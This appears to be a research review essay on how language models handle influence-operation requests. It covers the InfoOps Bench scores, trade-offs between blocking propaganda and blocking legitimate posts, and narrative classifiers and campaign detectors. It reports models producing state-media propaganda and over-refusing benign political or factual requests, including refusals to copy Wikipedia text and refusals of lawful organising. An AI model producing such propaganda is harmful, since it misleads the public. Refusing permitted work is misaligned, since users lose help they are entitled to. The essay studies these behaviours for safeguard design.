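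Training worked better than prompting. The researchers trained two models on 249 false notices, which the models learned to decline, and 249 genuine ones. They then tested the models on 204 real attacks that were not in the training data, taken from fact-checks and scam text messages. When asked to rate each message first, Llama carried out 27% of the harmful actions and Gemma-2-9B carried out 16%, compared with 56% and 85% for untrained models with a prebunk in the prompt. The trained Llama still completed 97% of legitimate requests, but Gemma completed only 84%. Without the rating step, the trained models carried out 71% and 44% of the harmful actions. Training can therefore transfer to new material, but the protection depended heavily on asking the model for a rating, which ordinary users would not do.

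In all these tests, the user is the one being deceived. A person running an influence operation knows the text is misleading and wants it anyway, so the model would have to refuse the task, which is different from spotting a falsehood. None of the three studies tested whether its lessons make a model more likely to refuse.

Knowledge of strategies can also help the operator. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o write 2,000 false claims, some with the playbook and some without. GPT-4o-mini rated the believability of claims written without it at 2.68 out of 7 on average, and those from the best version with it at 2.94. Giving GPT-4o-mini the full briefing lowered its ratings by more than this difference, but the test included no true claims, so it couldn't show whether the briefing made the model more suspicious of claims in general. A developer could give the playbook to a classifier that reads a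 model's output without giving it to the model itself.

How often models comply with requests to write falsehoods also varies with the country and language involved, which have little to do with how false a claim is. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that models were up to 22% more likely to spread misinformation about countries without Western roots, and that changing the language of the request could alter compliance by more than 30%. In one example, GPT-4o wrote an article based on a false claim about a Lebanese political figure but refused when the figure was British. Models may have less information about Lebanese politics, which could explain some of the difference between countries.

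Models also make the opposite error. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek models sometimes declined to repeat Wikipedia text about social issues, for reasons that included content policy, legal risk and misinformation. The models were given the text and asked only to copy it, so they did not need to judge whether it was true.

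## InfoOps Bench: how 17 models respond to claims from state media

A model that can recognise misleading text may still write it when asked. Quelle and colleagues published InfoOps Bench in July 2026 to measure how often this happens. They ask 17 models from eight developers to write social media posts promoting current claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked outlets, and they add new claims every week.

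### From state media to a score

A monitoring program collects about a million items a week from sources linked to the three states. It extracts the claims, scores how harmful each could be, and fact-checks them. Quelle and colleagues sample 50 claims a week and present each one to the models in four framings, which represent different ways of manipulating a model into helping.

Another language model classifies each answer by comparing it with the original claim. An answer can amplify the claim (make it more harmful, for instance by inventing details or sources), preserve it, or attenuate (weaken) it. *Compliance* is the share of answers that amplify or preserve the claim, and *integrity* is the share that do neither. Integrity therefore includes refusals as well as posts that tone down or contradict the claim.

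The judge agreed with human labels 92.3% of the time. Its error rate of nearly 8% is almost as large as the lowest compliance rates, so small differences between the best models mean little. The number of judged answers also ranges from 1,076 to 6,200 per model, so the models did not all face the same claims.

### Who wrote the posts

In the results of late July 2026, integrity ranged from 9.3% for Mistral's Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Models from the same developer mostly scored alike: 87% to 91% for Anthropic's three, 46% to 56% for OpenAI's three and 9% to 12% for Mistral's three. Scores depended much less on model size. The largest Ministral model did slightly worse than the two smaller ones, and Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, complied with two thirds of requests. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) likewise found that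 the number of parameters had no effect on refusals of politically sensitive prompts.

The table shows eight of the models. The last two columns come from control tests with legitimate claims.

| Model | Complied with state-media claims | Weakened state-media claims | Complied with uncontroversial facts | Complied with facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9% | 3% | 70% | 55% |
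| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 13% | 20% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25% | 14% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44% | 35% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite (Google) | 65% | 5% | 100% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 67% | 5% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 76% | 9% | 99% | 92% |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 91% | 7% | 96% | 98% |

Haiku and Sol avoided spreading claims in different ways. Haiku produced a post in 19% of cases. Sol produced one every time, but weakened the claim in 35% of its answers and presumably contradicted or dropped it in another fifth. An operator who gets a weakened post from Sol still has a draft to edit. The Ministral models did more than operators needed, amplifying the claim in 62% to 67% of their answers, so their posts were often more harmful than the original claim.

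### Haiku or Sol?

To control for blanket refusal, Quelle and colleagues also asked for posts about 50 uncontroversial political facts from the same countries and topics, such as France hosting the 2024 Summer Olympics. They then subtracted each model's compliance with state-media claims from its compliance with these facts. Haiku scores 61 percentage points (70 − 9) and Sol 51 (95 − 44), so Haiku seems better at distinguishing the two kinds of request.

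Dividing the rates of non-compliance gives the opposite result. Haiku failed to comply with 91% of the state-media claims and 30% of the plain facts, a ratio of about 3 to 1. For Sol the figures are 56% and 5%, or about 11 to 1. The 5% is only about ten answers, so Sol's true ratio could easily be from 6 to 19, but even 6 is twice Haiku's. Quelle and colleagues describe the GPT-5.6 models in one place as among the sharpest discriminators and in another as less sharp than Haiku.

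The more useful measure depends on how rare influence operations are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests for political posts come from one, and the models treat them as they did in the benchmark.

| Invented example | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Operation's requests not fulfilled, out of 100 | 91 | 56 |
| Legitimate requests not fulfilled, out of 9,900 | 2,970 | 495 |
| Share of unfulfilled requests that came from the operation | 3% | 10% |

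Haiku stops 35 more of the operation's requests but fails 2,475 more legitimate users, or about 71 for each additional request it stops. A developer should prefer Haiku's behaviour only if helping an operation with one post does at least 71 times as much harm as failing one legitimate user. If half of all requests came from operations, that ratio would be 0.7, and Haiku would be the obvious choice. The difference in percentage points gives both kinds of error the same weight, which suits an even split of requests much better than it suits the first case.

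But the ratio is also misleading on its own. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite complied with about two thirds of the state-media claims, yet its ratio is very large or infinite because its compliance rate on plain facts rounded to 100%. A developer needs both rates and an estimate of how common operations are.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Haiku, because much of its non-compliance on plain facts consisted of unsolicited advice about journalism ethics rather than refusals. The judge counted this advice as weakening the claim, but a user can delete it, so it is a nuisance that doesn't stop them from using the post. If such advice made up 20 of the 30 percentage points, and weakened answers counted as fulfilled for both sorts of claim, Haiku's ratio would rise to about 9 to 1. Sol wrote a post every time, so it would show no protection if only refusals counted.

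Claude Opus 5 showed much less over-blocking in Anthropic's own election test. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model declined every harmful request and only 0.17% of the legitimate ones, whereas in InfoOps Bench it failed to comply with 30% of requests involving plain facts. Anthropic counted refusals, while Quelle and colleagues also counted added caveats. The two tests also used different legitimate requests. Anthropic says those in its election test include creating campaign content and civic resources, and reflect how people actually talk to Claude about elections.

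The control claims in InfoOps Bench apparently went through the same four framings as the state-media claims, since 50 claims produced 200 prompts. If a framing sounds manipulative, a model may object to it even when the claim is about the Olympics. That refusal would be a behaviour-level safeguard working, but the control test would count it as over-blocking. Quelle and colleagues attribute Opus 5's 70% to broad political caution, but that doesn't explain why it complied with 83% of the facts critical of China, which are surely more political.

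### When avoiding a topic looks like safety

The facts critical of China came from a second control test. Quelle and colleagues chose 50 well-documented claims, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. A model that avoids such subjects will also decline to write many posts that Chinese state media would like, which will raise its integrity score.

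The effect can be large. A model that complies with 90% of requests has an integrity of 10%. If it also refused everything about China, and a third of the sampled claims concerned China, its integrity would rise to 40%, though it would be no better at recognising an operation.

DeepSeek V4 Flash shows the clearest signs of this. It complied with 96% of requests to promote uncontroversial facts and 67% of requests to promote claims from state-media campaigns, but only 18% of requests to promote documented facts critical of China, such as those about Tiananmen or Xinjiang. Kimi K3 has the highest integrity outside Anthropic's models, at 75%, and shares the best difference score, 63 points. That difference falls to about zero when the facts critical of China are used as the comparison. The developer's own content filter blocked 55 of the 200 prompts in that test before the model could answer.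 But topic avoidance can't fully explain Kimi's score, because the model fact-checked the claim in 74% of its answers to state-media requests. Not all Chinese models behave this way either. GLM 5.2 complied with 92% of the requests to promote facts critical of China.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the cause of such refusals more precisely. It used 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, in sets that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese-developed models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. Kimi K2.6, for example, gave a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. When the requests were in Chinese, the gap between those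 set in China and those set in foreign countries was much smaller, at about 20 percentage points, partly because the models more often deflected a request without openly refusing it.

The models refused requests to help organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government. But they also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time, and the fourth sometimes refused to classify. A model may therefore be able to draw the distinction a safeguard needs and still refuse requests that the safeguard should allow.

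American models also refused some topics more than others. GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash together refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* reports that when models only had to copy Wikipedia text, GPT-4.1's refusals were concentrated on articles about American political figures, especially Joe Biden.

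### Should true claims count against a model?

Quelle and colleagues count a true claim as potentially harmful if a state campaign is promoting it. They argue that a model that repackages a campaign's claim contributes to the campaign even if the claim is accurate. This approach also means they don't have to determine whether each claim is true before testing it.

Real operations support this choice. OpenAI describes a Chinese-origin campaign that exploited existing worries about energy prices and the local effects of data centres, and no fact-check could dismiss those worries. Deception can also be harmful in itself. Lawfare, a national security publication, discusses the Pentagon's 2022 review of its own online influence activities. Officials worried that fake personas and platform manipulation could damage American credibility even when the information was true.

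But a resident who opposes a data centre may ask for the same post. If a model refused to help because a Chinese outlet had also covered the subject, a foreign government could make any true story harder to write about by repeating it. Training a model to maximise integrity would push it towards this kind of refusal.

I think Quelle and colleagues are right to include true claims when measuring how useful a model would be to a propagandist. But the combined score is a poor target for training. Separate scores for false, true and uncheckable claims would show whether a model's integrity score rises because it rejects falsehoods or because it declines to repeat facts. The monitoring program's fact-checks should make this split possible.

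### New claims, unknown triggers

The benchmark helps show what a safeguard should target mainly because it is updated weekly. A developer cannot have trained a model on a claim that first appeared last week, so a stored list of falsehoods can't explain a good score on such claims. Anthropic's models must be responding to something more general.

That could be a familiar storyline, an implausible detail, a recognisable style or a suspicious framing. Fact-checking seems to account for some of it. Claude Opus 5 fact-checked the claim in 81% of its answers, compared with 3% for Ministral 8B. But Haiku complied slightly less often than Opus 5 while fact-checking in only 50% of its answers, so it must also rely on something else. The benchmark does not label claims by narrative, so its results cannot show whether a model recognised a new version of an old story or resisted a story it had not seen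 before. High integrity is compatible with claim-level, narrative-level and behaviour-level safeguards.

Matched requests like those of Liu and colleagues could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers could keep the framing and swap the claim for one from a different storyline, or keep the claim and change whether the user wants to publish under their own name or through invented people. A model's responses should change mainly with the storyline if it has a narrative-level safeguard, and mainly with the method of publication if it has a behaviour-level one.

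An Estonian benchmark already sorts its material by narrative. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the Estonian Language Institute and the volunteer group Propastop identified 14 broad categories of Russian influence. The institute ranks models on whether they avoid taking positions from Russia's strategic narratives. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Anthropic's models came top and Mistral's were in the bottom third. This broadly matches InfoOps Bench, although the judge was itself an Anthropic model. The Estonian benchmark tests how well a model rejects propaganda, but not whether it refuses to write posts for an operator.

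Neither ranking measures how much contested opinion the models block, because the benign claims in InfoOps Bench are facts that no reasonable person disputes. Anthropic uses a more suitable test, with 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing sides on 150 political topics, some asking for persuasive essays. Opus 5 refused fewer of these prompts than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and treated the two sides more equally. Researchers could put similar pairs through the InfoOps Bench framings to compare how models treat a state's narrative with how they treat a citizen's version of it.

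### Other tests of models asked to write propaganda

*When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) tested whether training can stop a model from using propaganda techniques. The researchers gave older models thesis statements from news articles and openly asked for articles in the style of propaganda. A detector classified 99% of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those by Llama 3.1. GPT-4o's rate stayed at 99% even with a standing instruction not to write propaganda.

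They then trained Llama on pairs of articles about the same thesis, rewarding the neutral version and penalising the propagandistic one. On 250 theses not used in training, the share of Llama's articles classified as propaganda fell to 10%, and the average number of manipulative phrases and similar devices per article fell from 24.1 to 1.8. This is good evidence that a safeguard targeting propaganda techniques can work on new subjects, though the new theses came from the same collection of news articles as the training material.

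Such a safeguard changes an article's style but not necessarily its message. An operator could still get a calm article arguing that supporting Ukraine is futile, which some readers may find more convincing. Jose and colleagues tested the trained models only on requests for propaganda, so it is unclear from their results whether the models could still write a rousing speech for an honest candidate. There is some reason for concern, because their detector for individual techniques classed a message about praying for "our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving.

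Anthropic's newer tests come closer to behaviour-level safeguards. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 120 simulated conversations, based on 12 scenarios, in which users gradually moved towards prohibited requests, such as packaging invented election claims as viral content. The model responded appropriately in 91% of them, a noticeably lower rate than for single requests. In one case it declined to write reactions to a debate from a set of fictional personas, because the posts could serve as templates for astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It objected to the invented voices regardless of what they would argue, so the same objection would cover any new narrative. However, a novelist or a teacher preparing a class exercise might want the same posts.

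Another of Anthropic's tests asks a model to run the whole operation, including creating accounts and replacing those that a simulated platform bans. Opus 5 refused these tasks. A version without safeguards was far from able to run such a campaign alone, so for now the more practical danger is probably a human operator who asks for the parts separately.

A model that does well on writing tasks may still handle propaganda badly when it answers questions. Claude Sonnet 5 complied with 10% of the requests in InfoOps Bench, which gives models no web search. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), commissioned by a group that studies disinformation, tested the same model with search on subjects that mainstream media hardly cover. Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers. Mistral Large did so in 71%,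 although the two developers' results were far apart in InfoOps Bench.

Chatbots did better on less obscure subjects. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false Russian, Chinese and Iranian narratives in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. But in a separate audit, NewsGuard found that Claude had presented as real a fabricated report attributed to the French magazine *Le Point*. The claim had appeared on a site in the pro-Russian Pravda network.

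Search could therefore help or harm a safeguard that relies on checking claims. A model can look up a rumour that is newer than its training data, but if only the operators' own websites mention the rumour, every search result may confirm it.

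## Classifiers that assign text to known disinformation narratives

InfoOps Bench does not show whether models recognise the storyline behind a claim. A developer can add a separate classifier rather than rely on the model's own judgement. This can be a claim matcher, which compares each text with a list of claims that people have already judged false, or a narrative classifier, which compares the text with written descriptions of storylines.

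### Matching a text with known claims

In *LAMBRETTA* (2023), Paudel, Blackburn and colleagues describe a claim matcher they built for Twitter. They began with 2,244 tweets about the 2020 US election that Twitter had marked with warning labels. One program split the tweets into separate statements, and another scored each statement from 0 for a subjective opinion to 1 for an objective claim. "And that, ladies and gentlemen, is how you steal an election" scored 0.285, while a sentence comparing 250 million votes with 1,200 proven cases of fraud scored 0.85. They kept statements that scored above 0.49, which left 900 claims.

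A ranking model then chose the keywords that best identified each claim. For the rumour that someone had cast votes for 10,000 dead people in Michigan, these were "michigan", "dead" and "ballot". A search for the keywords of all 900 claims found about two million more tweets. The researchers checked results by hand and found 3.93% false positives and 18.81% false negatives. They contrast their method with broad rules, such as labelling every post with a certain hashtag. An earlier study had found that 37% of TikTok videos with a COVID-19 label should not have had one.

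But Paudel and colleagues note that tweets about a false claim often debunk it or make fun of it, which is why they leave the final decision to human moderators. Their low rate of false positives therefore doesn't mean that a developer could safely block every match.

Claim matching has since become multilingual. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to match social media posts with fact-checked claims across languages. A Polish version of a rumour already debunked in English no longer needs its own entry in the fact-check database.

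### Two new claims a week

Someone still has to debunk a rumour before a claim matcher can detect it. *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025) reports that by December 2025 NewsGuard had debunked 400 false claims pushed by Russia about the Russia-Ukraine war, an average of about two a week since the full-scale invasion. Storm-1516, the campaign linked to the Eagle's Nest rumour, spread 24 false claims about the war in 2025, compared with 15 from the state outlets RT and Sputnik combined.

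The problem with the list is the delay before each entry appears. Paudel and colleagues cite research showing that fact-checks lag 10 to 20 hours behind a false story, and an operator can finish writing in that time. The list's length is not a problem, because software can search 400 entries almost instantly.

The same storylines last much longer. Maitland and Lee say Storm-1516's claims accuse Ukraine and its allies of corruption and other illegal acts. Those accusations could fit into one or two narratives. In a European study covering many subjects, Sosnowski and colleagues extracted 12,286 false claims from fact-checks and grouped them into 122 narratives, which gives a rough ratio of 100 claims per narrative.

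That ratio depends heavily on how the software groups claims. In *From Repetition to Recognition*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) applied a modified version of the same method to 1,892 news articles. It produced 141 narratives when each group needed at least 25 similar claims, and 4,069 when each needed only two. The method also discards claims that fit no group. The evidence supports the view that many claims share a storyline, but there is no natural number of storylines.

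### Matching a text with a description

To build a narrative classifier, a developer first writes a list of labels, usually with a sentence or two describing each. A language model can then read a text together with the list and name the labels that apply. Training examples can help but are not necessary.

Another method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The classifier computes how close a text's embedding is to that of each narrative's description and assigns every label that scores above a chosen threshold. This can mislabel texts, because embeddings capture the surface meaning of a sentence more reliably than what it implies. For example, "More aid can still win this war" and "More aid can't win this war" share nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be close even though the sentences contradict each other.

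*Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* (2026) uses narrative descriptions as search queries. It argues that a classifier with fixed labels cannot adapt as narratives change, whereas an analyst can type in the core message of a new narrative and get a ranked list of texts. This approach suits monitoring better than blocking.

The list also needs a "none of these" option. Without one, a model asked to choose the best label must assign a disinformation narrative even to unrelated text, such as a weather report.

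### Five texts and two filters

Suppose a developer wants to detect the narrative that supporting Ukraine is futile, and writes this definition:

*Statements that outside support cannot change the outcome of the war, so further aid wastes money or lives. Include texts that imply this. Exclude reports of individual defeats that draw no conclusion about aid, and texts that only report someone else's view.*

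The developer also has a claim matcher, whose list includes a debunked rumour about a leaked NATO memo on tank losses. The table shows what each filter should do with five invented texts.

| Invented text | Claim matcher | Narrative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated report: "A leaked NATO memo admits that Russia has destroyed 80% of donated tanks. More aid cannot change the outcome." | Flag | Flag |
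| True battlefield loss: "Ukraine's general staff confirmed that its troops had left the town after three weeks of fighting." | Pass | Pass |
| Sincere opinion column: "I supported the first aid packages. I no longer believe that another one can change how this war ends." | Pass | Flag |
| News report quoting an official: "'More weapons will only prolong a lost war,' the minister told parliament. Two opposition parties objected." | Pass | Pass |
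| Satire: "Leaked NATO memo: Russia has destroyed 80% of donated tanks, and the rest have found work on farms." | Flag | Unclear |

The claim matcher would have let all five texts through on the day before the fact-check. If the operator then replaced the memo with a secret Pentagon briefing about artillery, the matcher would miss the fabricated report again. The narrative classifier would catch both versions because the conclusion about aid stays the same.

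But the narrative classifier also flags the column, because it matches the definition as well as the fabricated report does. The developer could limit the definition to texts that rely on false claims, but then the classifier would have to check claims, including new ones that aren't on any list.

The classifier passes the news report and the battlefield loss only because the definition excludes them. Real definitions can be much broader. In one widely used collection, annotators are instructed to apply the label for associating Ukraine with Nazism to "any mention or hint" of the association. If the developer used similar wording for futility, the classifier could reasonably flag the minister's words and the retreat too.

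Requiring both filters to agree before flagging a text would catch the fabricated report and leave the column unflagged, but it would bring back the delay. Neither filter could tell an operator's copy of the column from the original. Doing so requires evidence from outside the text, such as near-identical messages on many accounts.

### How often classifiers choose the right label

The collection with the Nazism label comes from *SemEval 2025 Task 10*, a competition organised by Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025). It contains about 2,400 news articles on the war in Ukraine and climate change, in Bulgarian, English, Hindi, Portuguese and Russian. The labels cover 21 main narratives, divided into 74 sub-narratives plus an "Other" option, and an article can have several labels.

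The competition calculates an F1 score for each article and averages the scores. If an article has three correct labels and a classifier assigns three, the classifier scores 0.33 with one right and 0.67 with two. The best English system scored 0.438 on sub-narratives, which is closer to getting one label in three right than two, while random guessing scored 0.013.

*Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* (Fraile-Hernández, Peñas and Giedemann, 2026) tested how well language models detect narratives without training on labelled examples. The test data were the 101 English test articles from the competition and 1,600 tweets by Chinese, Russian, EU and US diplomats, half in English and half in Spanish. The tweets had at most six possible narratives for each of the four powers, such as "China is a benevolent power".

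On the tweets, the researchers' best system scored 0.62 in English and 0.65 in Spanish. On the articles, it scored 0.51 for main narratives and 0.40 for sub-narratives, which would have put it fourth in the competition. These scores come from the best of many set-ups, so a developer should expect somewhat lower ones. Still, the gap to trained systems is small, so a developer can add a new narrative to a safeguard by writing a description, without first collecting hundreds of examples.

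Human-written descriptions of the narratives raised scores on the tweets by an average of 1.5 percentage points compared with titles alone, while descriptions written by language models lowered them by about 4 points. The model-written descriptions were fluent but tended to blur the boundaries between narratives. For example, a model asked to elaborate on "supporting Ukraine is futile" might add corruption, war fatigue and energy prices, and the classifier would then flag articles about any of them.

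Fraile-Hernández and colleagues also varied how many runs had to agree before a label was assigned. They ran four models five times each on the articles. When they kept only labels that appeared in at least 11 of the 20 runs, the sub-narrative score was 0.40. When one run was enough, it fell to 0.20. They attribute the lower scores under the one-run rule to false positives, which in a safeguard would be wrongly flagged texts.

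None of these scores measures how often a classifier flags people who sincerely hold a view. The tweets all came from official accounts. Piskorski and colleagues chose articles partly by how likely they were to contain the narratives and how many persuasion techniques a program detected in them. Ordinary chatbot requests would include far more texts with none of these narratives. If an article sincerely argues for one of the listed narratives, flagging it counts as a success in the test.

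### New languages and new storylines

The table compares sub-narrative scores across languages. The untrained model is the largest that Fraile-Hernández and colleagues tested, and its scores are from tests with human-written descriptions and texts in their original language. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Language | Best competition system | Untrained model | Agreement between annotators |
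|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Russian | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Portuguese | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Bulgarian | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Hindi | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

The untrained model did about as well in Russian and Bulgarian as in English, and worse in Portuguese and Hindi. Outside English, it was tested on only 32 to 35 articles per language, once each, so these differences are uncertain. Translating the articles into English did not reliably help. With human-written descriptions, translation raised the Hindi score to 0.29 but lowered the Portuguese score to 0.16.

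Training does not guarantee good results in every language either. The team that won in English, Portuguese and Russian scored only 0.32 in Hindi. The Hindi winner scored 0.54 there, 0.17 in English and 0.03 in Russian. A developer who tests a classifier only in English may not notice that it fails in other languages.

It is harder to judge how well these classifiers handle new narratives. The competition used the same list of narratives for training and testing, so its trained systems were tested on new articles but not on new narratives. The models that were not trained for the task had no labelled examples of any narrative, which is a tougher test, but their original training data probably included a lot of text about the war and climate change. Upravitelev and colleagues warn that a model trained on text from after 2020 may seem to anticipate a new COVID-19 narrative when it is only drawing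 on later text in its training data. A cleaner test would use narratives that arose after the model's training data ended, and none of these studies did that.

### Who writes the list

Experienced media analysts who study misinformation wrote the competition's list of narratives. Piskorski and colleagues acknowledge that it reflects what interests analysts in Western institutions. The list includes "Criticism of climate policies", "Overpraising the West" and "Speculating war outcomes". These labels make sense for studying the news, because the researchers define a narrative as a recurring claim that promotes a viewpoint, whether or not it is false. But a chatbot that refused everything that fits these labels would refuse to help with a large share of ordinary political writing.

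Starting from false claims does not solve this. Sosnowski and colleagues used only claims that fact-checkers had rated false, but their program still derived a narrative that Europe is mismanaged, with excessive taxes, inequality and poor living conditions. They describe it as a broad critique of EU governance. The program dropped the false details when it summarised the claims, leaving an opinion that millions of voters hold.

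The problem is even clearer in a study by Upravitelev and colleagues, in which two annotators judged which computer-generated labels were recognisable disinformation narratives. One label that both accepted was the view that markets manage energy production better than government regulation. The program had found this view in 99 advertisements from a collection on climate obstruction, which explains why it seemed suspicious in that setting. Used as a general definition of disinformation, it would cover the platforms of many mainstream parties.

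Annotators also disagree about which articles contain a given narrative. Overall agreement on the competition's sub-narratives was 0.46, below the recommended minimum of 0.667, so curators reviewed the labels and resolved the disagreements. Agreement can be much higher when the narratives are fewer and broader. For the diplomats' tweets, it was 0.80 in English and 0.86 in Spanish on a similar scale (Cohen's kappa). Those annotators could also answer "leaning" when a tweet supported a narrative only subtly.

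Disagreement about which narrative a text promotes limits what any classifier can achieve. One tweet in the diplomatic collection, about the EU's response to the coronavirus and support for the Italian people, was officially labeled as promoting the narrative that the EU is a pioneering political actor. Only one of the models' 160 predictions matched that label. The models may have missed something, but a reader could also reasonably agree with them. In a safeguard, each such case would become a decision about whether someone may publish a text.

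### Keeping up when the storyline changes

Narratives change with events, though more slowly than claims. Sosnowski and colleagues found that false stories about COVID-19 moved from masks in 2020 to vaccines in 2021. In Ukraine, an early narrative that the war was fake declined relative to attacks on Zelensky. A narrative that Leopard tanks were ineffective appeared after their delivery to Ukraine. A broad "futility" label would already cover the tank story, but a list with a separate label for each weapon would need a new one.

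Researchers can revise the list of narratives by hand, as they did in 2026 with a well-known set of climate narratives from 2021, or use software to find candidates. The program by Sosnowski and colleagues selects fact-checks that rated every claim false, extracts the claims, groups those with similar embeddings and has a language model summarise each group in at most 15 words. The 10,493 fact-checks came from 14 organisations covering the EU and Norway, and the team translated them into English. The language-model steps cost about five dollars.

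The result scored 0.73 for similarity to about 200 expert-written narratives, where higher is better. Two general methods for finding narratives scored at most 0.61. The score ranged from 0.68 for narratives about LGBTQ+ people to 0.76 for COVID-19, so the method worked on quite different topics. When the researchers applied it to 4,202 Sputnik articles without fact-checks, it scored 0.67 against expert narratives about the war.

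These figures measure closeness in meaning, not the share of narratives the program found. Upravitelev and colleagues also give a reason to distrust such measures, since in some of their comparisons a simple method without a language model scored higher than more sophisticated ones. When a program is scored against an existing list, it also gets no credit for finding a narrative that the list lacks, even though finding such narratives is the main reason to run it.

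Upravitelev and colleagues therefore asked the two annotators, both co-authors, to judge the generated labels directly, using collections on climate obstruction and on the news. Depending on the collection and the method, 47% to 62% of the judgements accepted a label as a recognisable disinformation narrative. But the annotators often disagreed about which accepted labels lay outside the collections' topics. In one test, 53 labels were put in that group by at least one annotator, but only 14 by both. The team wants a larger panel with subject experts to judge these candidates before anyone adds them to an official list.

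Their results also show that a program can miss most narratives on a major topic. With the usual minimum of 25 similar claims per group, only 2% of the narratives from the news collection concerned climate change, although it was one of the two main topics. Allowing smaller groups raised the share to around 30%. An alternative that links claims in a network found narratives on both topics. It could also propose a narrative from a single claim. More than a third of its proposals for the news collection were of this kind, and the annotators accepted many of them.

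A program that needs 25 similar fact-checked claims to identify a narrative will miss the early stage of a campaign, because it can find the narrative only after the operation has repeated it many times. A program that proposes a narrative from a single claim can be faster, but someone must then decide whether the claim is the start of a campaign or just one person's opinion.

Definitions can also become outdated when the facts change. A prediction that an offensive will fail may be propaganda in spring but prove correct by autumn. Developers therefore need to retire or rewrite labels as well as add them. No study covered here tested how often they need to do this.

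None of them ran a claim matcher and a narrative classifier on the same new material, either. Paudel and colleagues compared their system only with other ways of finding tweets about a claim, such as keyword extraction and semantic search. A fair comparison would freeze both the claim list and the narrative definitions at a set date, then test them on later propaganda, news reports and sincere opinion pieces that argue for the same storylines.

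## TeleTwin: finding campaigns by similar messages across channels

A narrative classifier finds only storylines that somebody has already described, but a detector that compares accounts with each other looks for groups that keep publishing the same message, whatever that message is. Such a detector is hard to test because nobody knows for certain which accounts on a real platform belong to a campaign. Platforms can only publish lists of the operations they have caught.

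Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, got round this by creating the campaigns themselves. They collected 1.07 million messages posted from March to August 2025 in 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast to subscribers. A fifth of the messages concern the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They then had a language model write campaigns, which they inserted both into the real messages and into a "digital twin", a simulation in which the same model plays 100 of the channels, each based on the real channel's description, old posts and posting habits. The simulated channels react to each other and to the real posts of 20 state-affiliated channels.

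The twin was only a partial success. Its daily count of posts about the conflict closely followed the real count (r = 0.86), but on the first day of the war between Israel and Iran it only doubled, while the real count rose more than tenfold. The detectors also did much worse in the simulation. The good results below all come from campaigns hidden among real messages.

### Invented campaigns, five detectors

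Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. Each channel imitated the voice of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day about the news, plus either one or four posts that pushed the campaign's narrative. All the narratives were fictional. Some named an invented organisation, such as a relief group that supposedly diverted aid convoys. Others, called "generic", were vague rumours, for instance that a new humanitarian corridor would open. The researchers tested 20 campaign designs and generated each three times.

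Five detectors gave every channel a score. Three checked for identical texts, shared links or posts published at nearly the same time, and a fourth checked for posts with mostly the same words. The fifth, the semantic detector, compared embeddings from a multilingual model, so it could match an English post with a Russian one that meant the same.

A simple count of matching posts ranked large news channels highest, because they publish so much about the same events. TeleTwin therefore measured the tie between two channels as their number of matches divided by the square root of the product of their post counts. Two channels with 100 and 400 posts and 20 matches would have a tie of 20/√(100 × 400) = 0.1. A channel's score was the sum of its five strongest ties, so a small group of channels that shared an unusually large part of their output would stand out.

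Signals based on surface copying proved weak against AI-written campaigns, but they can still help with real ones. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) studied 2,646 French articles from the pro-Russian campaign Storm-1516. Nearly 10% shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in the ordinary French press. The researchers also found traces of instructions to a language model on 50 of the campaign's 84 websites.

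### High AUC, poor precision

When campaign channels posted four narrative messages a day, the semantic detector reached an AUC of 1.00 for every design, including those in which half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. With its threshold set to find 80% of campaign channels, it flagged at most 0.3% of organic channels (those the researchers had not invented). At one message a day with generic narratives, the AUC was still 0.87 to 0.94. But precision among the ten top-ranked channels fell to between 0.03 and 0.10, so an analyst who checked those ten would have found at most one campaign channel on average, about as many as in ten channels drawn at random.

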